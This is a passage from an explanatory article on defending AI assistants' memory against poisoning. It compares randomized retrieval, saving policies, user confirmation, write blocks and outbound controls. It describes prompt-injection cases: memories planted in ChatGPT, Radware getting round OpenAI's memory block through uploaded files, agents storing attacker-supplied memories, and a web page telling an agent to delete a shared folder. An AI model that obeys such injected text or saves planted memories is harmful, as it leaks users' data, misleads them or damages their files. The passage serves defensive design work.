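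If t of the m entries are poisoned, the chance that a draw includes at least one of them is

q = 1 − C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the worst case, every draw with a poisoned entry produces a malicious answer. The attacker then wins if this happens in at least three of the five draws, which has the probability

δ = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

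With 20 retrieved entries, five per draw and one poisoned entry, q is 0.25 and δ is about 10.4%. Sharma measured a success rate of 8.0% in 450 trials, below this limit. In a more realistic test, where the attacker talked to the agent and the agent wrote the poisoned memory itself, the scheme cut the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The guarantee depends on having few poisoned entries and a large store. The limit rises to 40.2% with two poisoned entries among the 20, and to 68.4% with three. To keep the limit near 10%, the software has to retrieve about 19 entries for each poisoned one. Rehberger planted dozens of memories in ChatGPT at once, so a vendor would also have to restrict how many memories one chat can add.

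Random draws also treat a true memory the same way as a planted one. If only one of 20 entries mentions the user's drug allergy, it too appears in a majority of the draws only about 10% of the time. In Sharma's test, correct answers to harmless questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but the test used a store of ten entries, where each has a 50% chance of being drawn. The scheme also needs ten model calls for each question instead of one. Sharma recommends replacing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates all earlier memories. A company might accept that for a policy database it can reload, but it would defeat the purpose of a personal assistant's memory.

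A simpler defence without a guarantee did about as well in Sharma's comparison, with attacks succeeding 3.8% of the time. It generates one answer with the memories and one without, and uses the second if the two disagree. This suits questions the model can answer without memories, but for personal advice it would discard the memories whenever they changed the answer.

### Asking the user or refusing to save

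A vendor can avoid some of these problems by having the assistant save less. Dash and colleagues compared two agents running on the same model. OpenClaw stored the attacker's memory in 34.3% of cases, and Hermes, which saves more freely, did so in 66.7%. For plausible false facts without a command, the rates were 8.3% and 64.5%. A narrower saving policy needs no detector or prompts, but the assistant will remember less of what the user wants it to.

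User confirmation leaves the decision to the user, who knows the most about herself. She can easily reject a memory that gives the wrong age or names a broker she has never heard of. She is less able to judge a claim about the outside world, such as the network guide's statement about passwords, so the confirmation prompt should show the text's source as well as its content. Confirmation works against split memories only if she notices their combined effect, which is unlikely when the pieces arrive weeks apart.

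The user would have to approve or reject each memory, and people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading, as the developers in Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands. A background memory manager would have to save its requests and show them later, when the user may no longer remember the chat.

The strictest guard blocks all saving to memory once outside text enters a chat, however the attacker phrases that text. If the block lasts until the chat ends, it also stops delayed tool invocation, which waits for the user's next message. OpenAI's block on memory after connector use worked on this principle, but Radware got around it through uploaded files, which were exempt.

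With a separate memory manager, the vendor would have to exclude such chats from the manager's input. Hiding only the document isn't enough, because the assistant's reply can repeat the attacker's claim.

How many genuine memories users would lose under this rule depends on how often outside text enters a chat. An assistant that searches the web for many of its answers would seldom be able to save anything. A vendor could soften the rule by still storing what the user types. If she looked up a recipe and then mentioned that she is vegetarian, the assistant could save that. But this exception would let in the prompts from "Summarize with AI" buttons, which arrive as the user's own message. Another option is to ask for confirmation only in chats that contain outside text. Users would then see fewer questions, and each would appear when there is a reason to read it.

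### Why neither control can replace the other

Suppose a vendor adopts both a write guard and an outbound control. Let w be the share of poisoned memories that get past the write guard, and e the share of attempted leaks that get past the outbound control. If the two controls fail independently, and every stored poisoned memory leads to a later leak attempt, the last column gives the share of attacks that succeed.

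| Attack | Write guard | Outbound control | Share that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off leak without a memory write | No effect | Blocks the request | e |
| Continuing leak through a planted memory | Keeps the instruction out of memory | Blocks each request, but the instruction stays | w × e |
| Biased advice from a planted preference | Keeps the preference out of memory | No effect | w |
| False fact about the user or the world | Keeps the fact out of memory | No effect | w |
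| Harmful action through a permitted tool | Helps only if a planted memory causes the action | No effect if the action stays within the user's accounts | w with a planted memory, otherwise all |

For example, let w be 15%, the average for AM-Sentry's strictest policy on the stronger models, and assume e is 10%. With both controls, 1.5% of continuing leaks succeed. If the vendor drops the outbound control, that figure rises to 15%, and every one-off leak succeeds. If it drops the write guard instead, 10% of continuing leaks succeed, and so does every attempt to plant a preference or a false fact.

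Even a perfect write guard wouldn't help with one-off leaks such as the one through Paul's coffee-shop site. Outbound controls, however good, wouldn't affect the companies that want assistants to recommend them.

The share w also differs between attacks, because scanners and scoring policies detect commands better than plausible statements. This makes them weaker against the memories that outbound controls can't help with. To stop biased advice, a vendor would do better with confirmation or a ban on saving, which don't depend on how the attacker phrases the memory.

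A false fact in memory can also cause a leak without the assistant sending any data. If the assistant has stored the network guide's claim and repeats it to a user with connection problems, she may type her password into the attacker's site herself. Her browser sends the request, so a control on the assistant's requests can't block it.

Guarding memory writes and closing outbound channels can both miss harmful actions. During a single chat, a web page might tell an agent to delete a shared folder, without the agent saving anything to memory or contacting an outside server. To prevent that, the vendor has to restrict the deletion tool, for example by having the agent ask the user before it deletes the folder.
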